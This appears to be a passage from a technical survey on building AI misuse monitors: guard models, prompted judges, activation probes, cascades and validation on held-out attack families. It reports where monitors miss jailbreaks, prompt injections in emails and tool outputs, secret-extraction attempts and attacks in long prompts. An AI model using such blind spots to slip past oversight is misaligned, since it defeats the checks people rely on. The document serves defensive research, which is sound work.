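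*GLiGuard* (2026) presents a classifier much smaller than most guard models and concludes from public benchmarks that larger models aren't necessarily better. Its classifier has an average F1 of 87.7 on prompts, compared with 89.4 for the best model, and 82.7 on responses, compared with 84.1 for the best model, Qwen3Guard-8B. A developer who needs speed could therefore use a smaller model with little loss on these benchmarks, but the Qwen3Guard results suggest that public benchmarks may fail to measure much of what a larger model adds.

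Kramár and colleagues gave the same prompt to three Gemini 2.5 models, none fine-tuned on harm labels, and had them screen requests for help with cyberattacks. The smallest, Flash Lite, missed 55.41% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, while Flash missed 6.06% and Pro 13.42%. The overall error was 3.71% for Flash Lite, 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro. Pro, the most capable of the three, was less likely than Flash to flag a request. It wrongly flagged 6.71% of short harmless security questions, compared with 14.09% for Flash, and missed 16.01% of short attacks, compared with 8.58%. These judges have no adjustable threshold, so it isn't possible to check whether Pro would outperform Flash at Flash's false-positive rate.

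### What narrow fine-tuning changes

Fomin tested a guard model, a judge and a linear probe on screening prompts. All three derive from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of training after pretraining. The guard model, Llama Guard 3, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The judge is the chat version, instructed to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and the probe uses the chat version's activations. The table gives recall, with the probe's threshold set separately to match the false-positive rates of the guard model and the judge.

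| Type of attack | Llama Guard | Probe at 3.0% | Judge | Probe at 4.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 97.4% | 63.9% | 85.8% | 67.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 55.6% | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Injections in emails, code and tables | 27.4% | 60.4% | 7.1% | 64.9% |
| Injections in tool outputs | Not tested | 87.9% | 21.5% | 94.5% |
| Attempts to extract a secret | 15.2% | 54.1% | 31.8% | 63.4% |
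| False-positive rate | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Fine-tuning seems to have made Llama Guard much better than the judge at detecting direct requests but much worse at detecting jailbreaks, where its recall was 28.9% and the judge's was 60.0%. The judge's slightly higher false-positive rate can explain only a little of the difference in recall. Llama Guard had plenty of capacity to recognise jailbreaks and started from the same knowledge as the judge, so its fine-tuning examples and its policy are the likely reasons. Meta built it to identify harmful content, and an email that tries to redirect an AI assistant may contain nothing that its policy prohibits.

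The comparison favours the probe because Fomin held out one dataset at a time for testing, so the probe usually trained on other attacks of the same broad type. Llama Guard and the judge received no such training in this study. However, Meta may have trained Llama Guard on some of the public datasets of direct requests, while the probe never saw the dataset it was tested on.

Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller classifier with 86 million parameters, did better than the probe at a strict threshold. It wrongly flagged only 0.4% of harmless prompts. At that rate, it caught 48.5% of jailbreaks and every attempt to extract a secret, while the probe caught 20.4% and 11.5%. The probe did better only on direct requests, by 9 points. But Prompt Guard 2 may have caught the extraction attempts by recognising Mosscap's fixed instructions, which nearly all of those prompts share.

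#### Two detectors with opposite failures

Fomin also tested two prompt injection detectors, one from ProtectAI and one from Deepset. Both are fine-tuned versions of the same small language model, DeBERTa-v3-base, so they have the same size and pretraining.

| | ProtectAI | Deepset |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests caught | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 73.6% | 96.6% |
| Injections inside other text caught | 8.0% | Over 99.9% |
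| Harmless prompts flagged | 4.2% | 82.4% |

One detector misses whole types of attack, and the other flags nearly everything. Capacity can't explain this difference. Their fine-tuning data differ, and some of the errors may come from the input format. Fomin had to convert conversations to plain text with a label for each speaker, a format that may not have appeared in either detector's training data.

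*GuardNet* (2026) describes another failure of the ProtectAI detector, which had an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 JailbreakBench prompts. The paper calls this evidence of memorisation. I think a simpler explanation is that the detector wasn't built for the task in the second test, in which case the zero is little evidence of overfitting. JailbreakBench's prompts are mostly plain requests, and Fomin found that the detector catches most jailbreaks but none of the plain requests.

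#### A judge depends on its instructions

A judge has no fine-tuning data to overfit, but the wording of its prompt can matter as much as training. Fomin tested four wordings with the Llama judge on about 10,000 prompts, some harmless and some with injections hidden in other text.

| Judge's prompt | Injections caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions this type of injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
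| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Asks it to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Mentioning the attack in the prompt more than doubled recall and reduced false alarms, so the original wording did not elicit the judge's full ability. The last version flagged 91.1% of harmless emails in one dataset, which would make it unusable. The Gemini judges that Kramár and colleagues tested were less sensitive to wording, possibly because the Gemini models are more capable or because their original prompt was already good.

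### General models against specialised products

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, argue that general capability matters more than specialised training. Their benchmark, BELLS, contains 990 direct prompts, a third of them harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. The researchers tested several commercial and open-source detectors, which they call supervisors, and general language models that they simply asked to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. The score is

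¼ × recall on direct requests + ¼ × recall on jailbreaks + ½ × (1 − false-positive rate)

GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.926. The best specialised product, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820, and Prompt Guard scored lowest, at 0.646. A monitor that flagged nothing would score 0.5. NeMo was also a judge, built on the older GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt. It wrongly flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts, compared with GPT-4's 1.5%, which suggests that the underlying model mattered more than the prompt.

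Some specialised systems had learned to recognise jailbreaks but little else. LLM Guard caught about 80% of jailbreak versions of harmful requests but only 0.2% of direct ones. (The two column headings in the paper's summary table appear to be swapped, judging by its results for each category of harm.) An accompanying post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, adds that some supervision systems flagged anything in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

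Testing a jailbreak detector on plain requests is a little unfair. The researchers reply that a deployed filter has to handle every kind of misuse. This is a good reason not to use such a detector alone, but it doesn't show that a specialised detector generalises badly within its own task. Llama Guard 4, which Meta did build to detect harmful content, caught between 43% and 87% of direct requests, depending on the category. GPT-4 did better in every category except unauthorised expert advice, where the two models may apply different definitions of harm. The researchers couldn't plot performance against size because most of the companies don't publish parameter counts.

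They ran these tests in January and February 2025, and specialised systems have since caught up on content moderation, meaning the detection of harm without a jailbreak. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested 33 systems from 17 developers on prompts and responses. The best specialised and general systems caught 93% to 96% of harmful content in the moderation tests, and the specialised ones were typically about five times as fast. On jailbreaks, general models had higher median recall on three of four datasets and a lower median false-positive rate. Two dedicated detectors performed best on prompt injection.

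These results make me more doubtful that fine-tuned guard models merely memorise public benchmarks. Waibl and colleagues wrote or generated most of their data, and had a language model paraphrase the generated moderation examples to remove traces of the generator that a classifier might recognise. The best specialised systems still did well. But the researchers kept only clear-cut cases, while most of Young's new prompts were not clear-cut, so a guard model could plausibly do well on one test and badly on the other.

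The newer study also weakens the original claim about capability. Within a family of models, more capable versions didn't reliably catch more, although newer or larger ones tended to raise fewer false alarms. Gemini Pro and Flash show the same pattern in the cyberattack test.

### Passing uncertain cases to a judge

A developer doesn't have to choose between a cheap probe and an expensive judge. A cascade uses the probe on everything and asks the judge only about the cases in between two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If s is the probe's score,

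- s ≤ τ₁: pass the text
- τ₁ < s < τ₂: use the judge's verdict
- s ≥ τ₂: flag the text

Sending only the uncertain cases to a judge works like early exit in a polynomial probe, except that the judge is a separate model. If 8% of a million requests score between the lower and upper thresholds, the judge reads 80,000. The two-stage system of Cunningham and colleagues has no upper threshold, because its first stage cannot block a request on its own.

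It may seem odd that a cascade could be more accurate than the judge, when the judge is usually the better classifier. It can happen if the probe is better on the cases where it is confident. Here is an invented example with 1,000 requests:

| Errors | 920 confident cases | 80 uncertain cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Judge alone | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Cascade | 10 | 12 | 22 |

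Kramár and colleagues found that, on cyberattack prompts, passing about 8% of cases from their rolling-attention probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either classifier alone. The probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash (2.41% compared with 8.74%) but more attacks spread over several turns (26.25% compared with 13.51%). Even a cascade that used about a fiftieth of Flash's compute had a lower error than Flash alone.

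However, the evidence that accuracy improves is weak, while the saving in compute is much more certain. The error bars for accuracy are wide and overlap for most of the settings compared. The researchers also used the test results to choose the best amount of deferral, which makes that setting look slightly better than it would on fresh data.

Flash worked better than Pro as the judge at every level of compute, even though the researchers didn't count the compute Pro uses to reason before answering. Sending more cases to the judge reduced the error at first, but past a certain point the error rose again.

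A cascade helps with a new attack only if the probe's score falls in the middle band, where cases go to the judge. The plain attention probe missed most attacks inside very long prompts. If it scored them below τ₁, the bottom of that band, a judge behind it would never have received them. A developer can lower τ₁ so that more cases reach the judge, but has to check that unfamiliar harmless traffic won't overload the judge.

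## Training data and model prompts that improve transfer

A judge that runs after a probe can't catch an attack that the probe confidently passes, so the probe has to work on unfamiliar text. Increasing the probe's capacity has had mixed results. A developer can instead keep the probe's architecture and change either its training texts or the activations it reads.

### Hard negatives

If the training data has no harmless texts that contain a harmful dataset's marker, reweighting can't supply them, but developers can add new ones. A hard negative is a harmless text that resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process.

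Suppose a training set has 1,000 harmful texts, and 900 of them contain the same alarming word. The table shows how well that word predicts harm when the harmful texts are combined with each of three different sets of harmless texts.

| Harmless training texts | How many contain the word | Chance of harm if the word is present | Chance of harm if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary texts | 10 | 98.9% | 9.2% |
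| The same texts plus 890 hard negatives | 900 | 50% | 9.2% |
| 1,000 counterparts, one for each harmful text, with the same vocabulary | 900 | 50% | 50% |

When the harmless examples are ordinary texts, the word alone almost determines the label. The 890 hard negatives weaken this shortcut, but the word's absence still suggests that a text is harmless. Only the matched counterparts make the word useless for predicting the label, so the classifier has to learn some other difference between the two classes. But matched pairs alone would include no ordinary conversations, so the training data needs both ordinary texts and matched counterparts.

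*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on its guard models for prompts, describes a large-scale use of this approach. The company wrote a policy with 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, it generated harmless prompts that keep the topic and vocabulary but change the intent. It also added unrelated harmless prompts to limit false alarms on ordinary traffic. Harmful and harmless prompts both appear in all 46 languages, so that the models don't learn to associate a particular language with harm.

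The smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averages an F1 of 90.9 on seven public benchmarks, ahead of open guard models with up to 27 billion. The 4-billion-parameter version reaches 92.0, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%, compared with 4.3% for the smaller model. These results don't isolate the effect of the matched pairs, since the competing models differ in much more than their hard negatives. They are also the vendor's own figures on public benchmarks, where some guard models do far better than on new prompts.

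It is difficult to check that hard negatives, prompts that look harmful but aren't, really are harmless. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes 18 types, including words with two meanings, crimes in fiction and discussions of history, but uses them to train a model's own refusals rather than a monitor. The researchers discard any generated prompt that the guard model WildGuard classifies as harmful. This removes prompts that really are harmful, but it also removes harmless ones that WildGuard misclassifies, and those might be the most useful examples for training a monitor.

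### Training data generated from a written policy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe Anthropic's earlier system for blocking help with weapons, which screens both requests and responses. They start from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describes forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden part includes obtaining restricted chemicals, and the permitted part includes school chemistry and common medicines. They turn the rules into training data as follows:

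1. A language model without refusal training writes requests for every category, then harmful and harmless responses to them.
2. A second, prompted model filters out accidental refusals.
3. Automatic transformations translate the texts, paraphrase them or wrap them in known jailbreaks, while the labels stay the same.
4. The researchers add a pool of ordinary harmless texts and fine-tune one language model to classify requests and another to classify responses.

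Adding synthetic data for the permitted half of the policy improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%, compared with using only the pool of ordinary texts. Harmless examples help a classifier catch attacks because they let the developer set a lower threshold. If the classifier confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry, the developer has to set a high threshold to keep false alarms rare, and more attacks get through.

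The permitted content included three kinds of text: harmless chemistry, other harmless subjects, and harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry. Removing any one of them made the classifiers worse, especially the one for responses. The third kind includes hacking and counterfeiting, which count as permitted because the classifiers are meant to detect only chemical weapons. These texts share the target's harmful intent but not its vocabulary, so the classifiers can't rely on harmful intent alone.

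Sharma and colleagues had a pipeline that automatically generated new attacks and balanced them with hard negatives, which were harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as "What is sarin gas?" In preliminary experiments, these questions were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the training data noisier, and the researchers did not use the pipeline's output to train their chemical-weapons classifiers. A hard negative presumably helps only if its label is clearly right under the policy.

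#### Transfer to new jailbreaks

The researchers tested the system on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training transformations. The guarded model blocked more than 95% of held-out attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone, while refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. All the attempts were versions of ten questions about chemical weapons, so the test measures transfer to new techniques and provides little evidence about new topics. The researchers also chose the thresholds to maximise recall on their jailbreak dataset. If that dataset included the held-out attempts, the result is slightly inflated.

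The classifiers still flagged many harmless expert questions. They flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26% of those from GPQA, which has much harder science questions. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer of these false alarms at the same level of robustness, so the extra capacity seems to have helped them tell advanced chemistry from weapons chemistry.

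Sharma and colleagues also varied the training data and the size of the classifier separately. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate improved with more training data and, in general, with more types of transformation. The second result is fairly direct evidence that broader data improve transfer. Larger classifiers also did better, and those screening requests had a smaller gap in performance between familiar and held-out jailbreaks. Better pretraining may explain part of this, but one would expect the opposite if extra capacity mainly led to overfitting.

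### From synthetic conversations to real ones

McKenzie and colleagues trained much smaller classifiers on synthetic data and tested them on real text. The classifiers were trained to detect high-stakes situations rather than harm, so the results are only indirect evidence about screening for harm.

When they simply asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes texts, particular words gave away the label. They therefore generated the data in stages:

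1. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations that shared a subject and a type of user. In one pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, or lose interest in the school's compost project.
2. GPT-4o wrote a message for each situation and made the two messages as similar as possible. The researchers varied the tone, length, style and language, with texts in English, French, German and Hindi.
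3. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded ratings of 4 to 7 and any rating that GPT-4o gave with low confidence. They also removed texts dominated by the words that best predicted the label.

This left about 8,000 texts. The pairing was looser than in the invented example, and words still predicted the label well. A word-count classifier reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data, though the paper doesn't make clear whether that was before or after the last filter.

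#### Six ways to pool the tokens

All six probes used activations from the same middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B but pooled the tokens differently. One each used the mean, the maximum, the last token, the highest average over 40 consecutive tokens, a mean weighted towards the highest scores (the softmax probe), and an attention-weighted mean. The attention, softmax and mean probes did best. The researchers think this is because judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation.

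The attention probe has two lists of 8,192 weights, while each of the others has one. The attention probe did best on the development data, but the softmax probe did slightly better on the test data, so doubling the number of weights made little difference. On small training sets, the plain mean did best of the three. The more flexible pooling rules needed more examples before they outperformed it, as one would expect from the theory of overfitting.

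#### Where the 0.91 comes from

AUC was above 0.99 on fresh synthetic texts, while the attention probe averaged 0.916 across six outside datasets. Five contain real text: chats with an assistant, medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. The sixth, ToolACE, contains synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools.

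The probe had learned more than vocabulary, because a classifier based on word statistics and trained on the same texts did much worse on these datasets. Within the synthetic data, probes trained on one language, tone, length or style also worked well on the others. But the researchers didn't compare broad and narrow training sets on the real datasets, so we don't know how much of the 0.916 came from the variety in the training data.

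The test was also easier than a real deployment in some respects. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the definition of high stakes stayed the same, and the researchers left out ambiguous cases. They also used separate portions of four of the datasets during development. They held out the other two datasets completely. The probes had an AUC of 0.90 on the provocative prompts, better than most of the language models in the comparison, but did worse than nearly all of them on the mental-health posts.

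Some errors came from the synthetic data. Phrases such as "minor wound", which were common in low-stakes examples, lowered the probe's score even when the situation was serious. Others came from information missing from the text. Looking up a stock price is routine in most settings but high-stakes for an automated trading service, and the probe missed many cases of this kind in ToolACE.

Adding labelled examples from a test dataset's own source improved the probes a lot. Even 32 examples helped, and with enough of them the probes overtook a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Starting from the synthetic data was still better than using the real examples alone, even with 256 of them. A developer who has found a few dozen examples of a new attack could therefore benefit greatly from retraining, although this experiment didn't involve attackers who change their methods in response.

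McKenzie and colleagues also fine-tuned whole language models on the same synthetic texts. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters transferred better than the probes, while a Gemma model with 12 billion transferred worse. Poorly chosen training settings may explain the Gemma result, so the comparison doesn't clearly show whether capacity helps or hurts transfer.

### Asking the monitored model to classify

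The activations that a probe reads depend on what the model is processing at that point. David and Fomin use this by appending a short instruction after the user's turn, which tells the model to start its response by stating whether the input is malicious or benign. A linear probe reads the activations at the instruction's last token. The system then discards the instruction, and the model answers the user without it. The instruction adds only 29 tokens, and the probe's capacity doesn't change because it still reads one activation vector.

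The tests cover prompts, not responses, and follow the leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) procedure on 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain harmful prompts. The table shows the change in average AUC, in points, compared with a probe that reads the prompt without added text.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
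| An instruction to read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify by length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| Classify as "A" or "B", without saying what they mean | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

On Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels did about as well as the meaningful ones. David and Fomin conclude that the improvement comes from asking the model to classify, whatever the criterion. Qwen's AUC was already about 94% without an instruction, which left little room for improvement.

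The Llama results don't fit this conclusion perfectly. Classifying by length is also classification, but asking for it made the probe worse. The poor average for "read carefully" comes from a single dataset, Mosscap, where AUC fell from 82.8% to 63.4%. Without Mosscap, that instruction would have gained about 1.9 points on Llama, and the malicious-or-benign instruction about 4.2. Classification still looks better, but the benefit of a neutral instruction is further from zero than it appears in the table.

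The choice of labels matters much more when false alarms must be rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, naming the malicious and benign classes raised recall by 19.6 points on Llama, 4.5 on Qwen and 24.2 on Gemma. Labelling the classes "A" and "B" raised recall by 17.6 points on Gemma but lowered it by 8.4 on Llama, even though AUC on Llama had improved. Recall is noisy at such a strict threshold, but on Llama and Gemma the meaningful labels beat "A" and "B" on all nine datasets.

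#### Probes that pool over all tokens

Adding text also helps probes that pool over several tokens. David and Fomin tested five added texts with four pooling methods on two layers of each model, and AUC improved in 110 of the 120 comparisons. The fact about the ocean improved AUC in 21 of its 24 comparisons, with an average gain of 0.9 points over all 24. The malicious-or-benign instruction improved it in 23 of 24, with an average gain of 1.25 points. Most of the gain for pooling probes therefore seems to come from adding any text at all, perhaps because the extra tokens give the model more opportunity to process the finished prompt.

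#### Aligning the directions of harm

The researchers' explanation is that, without an instruction, each source of attacks has its own direction of harm in the activations. For a source A, they calculate

d_A = average activations of A's harmful prompts − average activations of harmless prompts

and compare the directions for different sources by their cosine, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. On Gemma, the average cosine was 0.18 without an instruction and 0.90 with one that asked for a classification. If a probe has learned source A's direction, a move of length 1 along source B's direction changes its score by only 0.18 in the first case and by 0.90 in the second. A linear probe trained on some sources would therefore recognise others much more easily.

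They tested this by computing a direction from all sources but one and using it to rank the prompts from the source left out. On Gemma, adding any text raised AUC from 0.74 to about 0.93, even the fact about the ocean, which improved the trained probe by only 1.29 points. The explanation fits Llama even less well, because Llama's directions already transferred with an AUC of 0.93 before any text was added, yet its trained probe gained the most from the instruction. Alignment may be part of the reason on Gemma, but something else must be helping on Llama.

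#### Instructions can overfit too

Describing the expected attacks in the instruction may make the probe transfer less well. David and Fomin report preliminary evidence that instructions with content specific to one benchmark did worse on other kinds of text. They give no figures, tested only one kind of text, and couldn't fully separate the effect of the content from that of the source. The finding is still plausible, because choosing the wording by its results on familiar attacks is a form of fitting, even though it adds no weights to the probe. David and Fomin recommend a broad criterion instead. Their benchmarks contain chat-style prompts, so it is uncertain whether the method works on tool outputs or multi-turn conversations.

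#### Compared with a richer probe

In the same experiments on Llama, adding an instruction to the prompt improved a simple probe roughly as much as replacing it with a larger one. The single-token linear probe had an average AUC of 0.898 without an instruction and 0.936 with the 29-token malicious-or-benign instruction. A probe that applies a small neural network to every token had an average AUC of 0.934 without an instruction and 0.952 with the same one.

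The neural probe also beat simple mean pooling for every model and layer, by 0.2 to 2.2 points without an instruction and by similar amounts with the malicious-or-benign instruction. Fomin, by contrast, found that pooled AUC dropped with a neural probe on Llama. The newer probes read every token, and their AUC is calculated separately for each harmful dataset, so mismatched score scales may affect it less. The earlier drop therefore looks less like a general weakness of neural probes on unfamiliar sources.

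## Choosing capacity and thresholds with held-out attacks

Published results are mixed on whether higher-capacity probes do better on attacks from unfamiliar sources, so developers have to test which capacity suits their own data and model. An ordinary validation set contains the same shortcuts as the training data, so developers can learn more by holding whole sources and attack families out of training and comparing candidate monitors on them.

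Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that choosing a model's settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting its weights. It therefore needs its own assumption about how new data will relate to old. They worked with image classifiers that have to cope with a new domain, meaning a new source of images, such as cartoons instead of photographs. They distinguish three ways of choosing:

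| Method | What the developer maximises | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Same-source validation | Accuracy on fresh examples from the training domains | New data resemble the training data |
| Leaving one domain out | Average accuracy on training domains left out in turn | Old and new domains come from a common pool |
| Oracle | Accuracy on examples from the new domain | The developer already has labelled new data |

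Developers of monitors rarely have labelled examples of next year's attacks, so in practice they choose between same-source validation and leaving domains out.

### The procedure

1. Group the data by source and attack family. Keep near-copies together, such as translations and paraphrases of one request. Harmless texts need groups too, because false alarms also vary by source.
2. Set some groups aside as a private final test.
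3. Choose one of the remaining groups as the outer group and leave it out.
4. Run an inner loop on the other groups. Leave out each of them in turn, train every candidate on the rest, and score it on the group left out. A candidate is a complete combination of feature map, pooling rule, regularisation strength and rule for setting the threshold. Pick the candidate with the best inner results.
5. Retrain that candidate on everything except the outer group, and test it on the outer group.
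6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with every group as the outer group. The average outer result estimates how well this way of choosing a monitor works on an unfamiliar group.
7. Run the inner loop once more on all the groups except the private ones, train the winner on all of them, and test it once on the private set.

A held-out attack family contains no harmless texts, so the developer can pair it with a harmless source and leave them out together. The developer should also leave out similar sources, such as AdvBench and HarmBench, together.

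Candidate classifiers need a rule for setting the threshold rather than a fixed number such as 0.8, because each round of training can change the scale of the scores. One possible rule is to set the threshold so that the classifier flags the highest-scoring 1% of harmless texts in a calibration set not used in training.

The number of training runs grows quickly. With eight groups and 30 candidates, the inner loops need one run for each candidate and each pair of groups left out, or 30 × 28 = 840 runs. (A run that leaves out groups A and B serves both the loop with A as the outer group and the loop with B as the outer group.) Steps 5 and 7 need at most another 241. This is practical for probes on a single layer, especially if the developer saves the activations to disk and reuses them, as Kramár and colleagues recommend. Guard models would need far more compute, so their developers may have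 to settle for one fixed set of validation groups and another of test groups.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used a small version of this procedure for linear probes that screen prompts. The training data came from XSTest, whose harmful prompts contain the same alarming words as its harmless ones. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, each pairing a harmless type with its harmful counterpart. Each round held out one group to test the probe and used an inner loop over the other seven to choose which layer the probe read. The chosen layer varied a lot between rounds, from 12 to 23 on one Llama model. Any two rounds share six of their seven training groups, so their results aren't independent, and Tsatsos warns that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow.

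A classifier that sees only the text is also a useful comparison. On OR-Bench, a benchmark that Tsatsos kept out of training, a classifier based on short sequences of characters had an AUC of 0.640. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.669, so it offered little beyond what the characters already provided. The probe on the largest Qwen model did much better, at 0.840.

### Evidence that whole groups choose better

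Nobody seems to have directly compared these selection methods on harm monitors, and the results for image classifiers are mixed. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that versions of a model with high accuracy on validation data from the same source as the training data often do badly on the new domain, probably because misleading correlations in the validation set affect which version is chosen.

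Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the opposite. With ordinary training, models chosen by same-source validation averaged 67.0% accuracy on new domains, compared with 63.8% for models chosen by leaving a domain out. But most of this gap comes from one of the seven datasets, Colored MNIST, where the accuracies were 52.0% and 34.2%. In that dataset, the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain. On the other six, the average accuracies were 69.5% and 68.7%. The researchers caution that their result doesn't make same-source validation the right method. Choosing models on the new domain itself gave 68.9% across all seven datasets, so neither realistic method reliably found the best settings.

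In the version of their paper published in 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared fourteen training methods and found that none beat ordinary training by more than one point on average.

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) reply in *Finding lost DG* that 20 random settings per method are too few to tune a neural network accurately. They repeated the comparison with linear classifiers on fixed image features, which are similar to linear probes on activations. In all 11 tests, choosing settings by leaving out a domain led to a stronger penalty on large weights. Accuracy on new domains was higher in eight tests and at most 0.2 points lower in the other three. The largest gain was on a set of wildlife photographs, where accuracy rose from 38.8% to 45.4% with a penalty about 250 times as strong on average.

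Li and colleagues' result seems less decisive than they claim, because it covers only one kind of classifier on images. Still, a developer of linear probes has more reason to follow it than the neural-network result. It also suggests that settings chosen on a random split, like those of Oldfield and colleagues, may regularise too weakly for unfamiliar attacks.

#### Why the number of groups matters

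The same paper proves a bound that explains why new domains call for more caution. Suppose there are n training domains with m examples each, and that losses lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

expected loss on new domains ≤ training loss + 2R(mn) + 2R(n) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2mn ) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

R(k) measures capacity by how closely the class of classifiers can fit random labels on k examples. A bound for familiar data would have only the terms with mn, the total number of examples. The terms with n alone, the number of domains, shrink only when the developer adds domains, so capacity that is safe for thousands of familiar texts can still be too high for a handful of domains.

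With 17 domains and δ = 0.05, the last term alone is 0.99, so the bound is useless however many texts each domain contains. Reducing that term to 0.05 would take about 6,600 domains. Like the other bounds, this one is far too cautious to use as a forecast, but it suggests that a developer with plenty of texts and few attack families should collect more families first.

The theorem assumes that domains are independent random draws from a common pool. Attack families fit this assumption badly, since people often develop new techniques because the old ones stopped working.

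### An invented example

Suppose a developer compares a linear, a quadratic and a neural monitor. The figures in this table are invented and show recall in percent, with each threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate.

| Monitor | Random split | Family A | Family B | Family C | Family D | Held-out mean | Worst family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90 | 70 | 66 | 72 | 60 | 67 | 60 |
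| Quadratic | 94 | 78 | 74 | 75 | 61 | 72 | 61 |
| Neural | 97 | 85 | 80 | 77 | 30 | 68 | 30 |

A developer who relied on the random split would choose the neural monitor, but the quadratic monitor does best on both the held-out mean and the worst family. The neural monitor has the highest recall on three of the four families but misses 70% of the attacks in family D.

The quadratic monitor's mean of 72% is too high as a forecast, because the developer used the same four results to choose it. The outer loop corrects for this. For simplicity, we assume that leaving out a second family wouldn't change any of the figures. With A as the outer group, the means over B, C and D are 66% for the linear monitor, 70% for the quadratic and 62% for the neural. So the developer picks the quadratic monitor, which catches 78% of A. The quadratic monitor also has the highest mean when B or C is the outer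 group.

With D as the outer group, the developer sees only A, B and C, where the neural monitor has the best mean, at 81%. It then catches 30% of D. The average outer result is therefore

(78 + 74 + 75 + 30) / 4 ≈ 64%

This is 8 points below the quadratic monitor's mean. The difference reflects a real risk, since the next new family could be like D, and the developer could not have predicted the result on D from the other three families.

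#### Mean or worst case

The mean weights all four families equally. If family D makes up less than about 14% of attacks and the other three split the rest equally, the neural monitor catches more attacks overall than the quadratic one. A developer who has seen few attacks of type D might therefore prefer the neural monitor. But attackers who discover that D gets through can use it as often as they like, so the worst family deserves more weight than its past frequency suggests.

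Judging monitors by their worst family makes the result depend on a single group of attacks. If family D contains 100 attacks, a recall of 61% has a 95% margin of about plus or minus 10 points. That margin is too wide to separate the linear and quadratic monitors on D, but the neural monitor's 30% is clearly worse. A sensible compromise is to set a minimum recall for every family, say 50%, reject any monitor that falls below it, and compare the rest by mean recall.

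The two criteria may conflict less often than this example suggests. In experiments with linear classifiers, Li and colleagues found that nearly the same regularisation strength was best for the average domain and for the worst one. Their bounds also predict this, because the bound for a bad domain rises and falls with the bound for the average.

#### Preferring the simpler monitor

A common rule is to choose the simplest candidate whose mean is within one standard error of the best. The quadratic monitor beats the linear one by 8, 8, 3 and 1 points on the four families. The mean difference is 5 points with a standard error of 1.8, so the developer would keep the quadratic monitor. If the mean difference had been 1.5 points with the same standard error, the developer would choose the linear one.

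Even the 5-point lead is uncertain. With only four families, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 11 points.

A more complex monitor may rely on clues about the source that none of the held-out groups exposed. The simpler one also usually takes less compute to run and is easier to explain. But preferring the simpler monitor is only a way to break ties. Sharma and colleagues' larger classifiers coped better with new jailbreaks, and a developer who always chose the smallest candidate would have lost that benefit.

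#### The best of many

Comparing more candidates makes the winner's score less trustworthy. Suppose all the candidates are equally good, and that each measured recall has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The winner will then look better than it really is by this much on average:

| Number of candidates | Average exaggeration, in points |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 |
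| 2,500 | 7.0 |

In practice the candidates are all tested on the same texts, so their errors are correlated and the exaggeration is smaller. It still affects both the held-out mean and the random-split score. Only groups that were not used in the selection give an unbiased estimate.

### How the Gemini researchers chose their probes

Kramár and colleagues used one weighted error to set thresholds and choose between training runs, for probes that screen prompts:

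error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here eᵢ is the error rate on dataset i. The weight wᵢ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The last weight is low because the researchers accept occasional false alarms on harmless security questions, but almost never on ordinary prompts.

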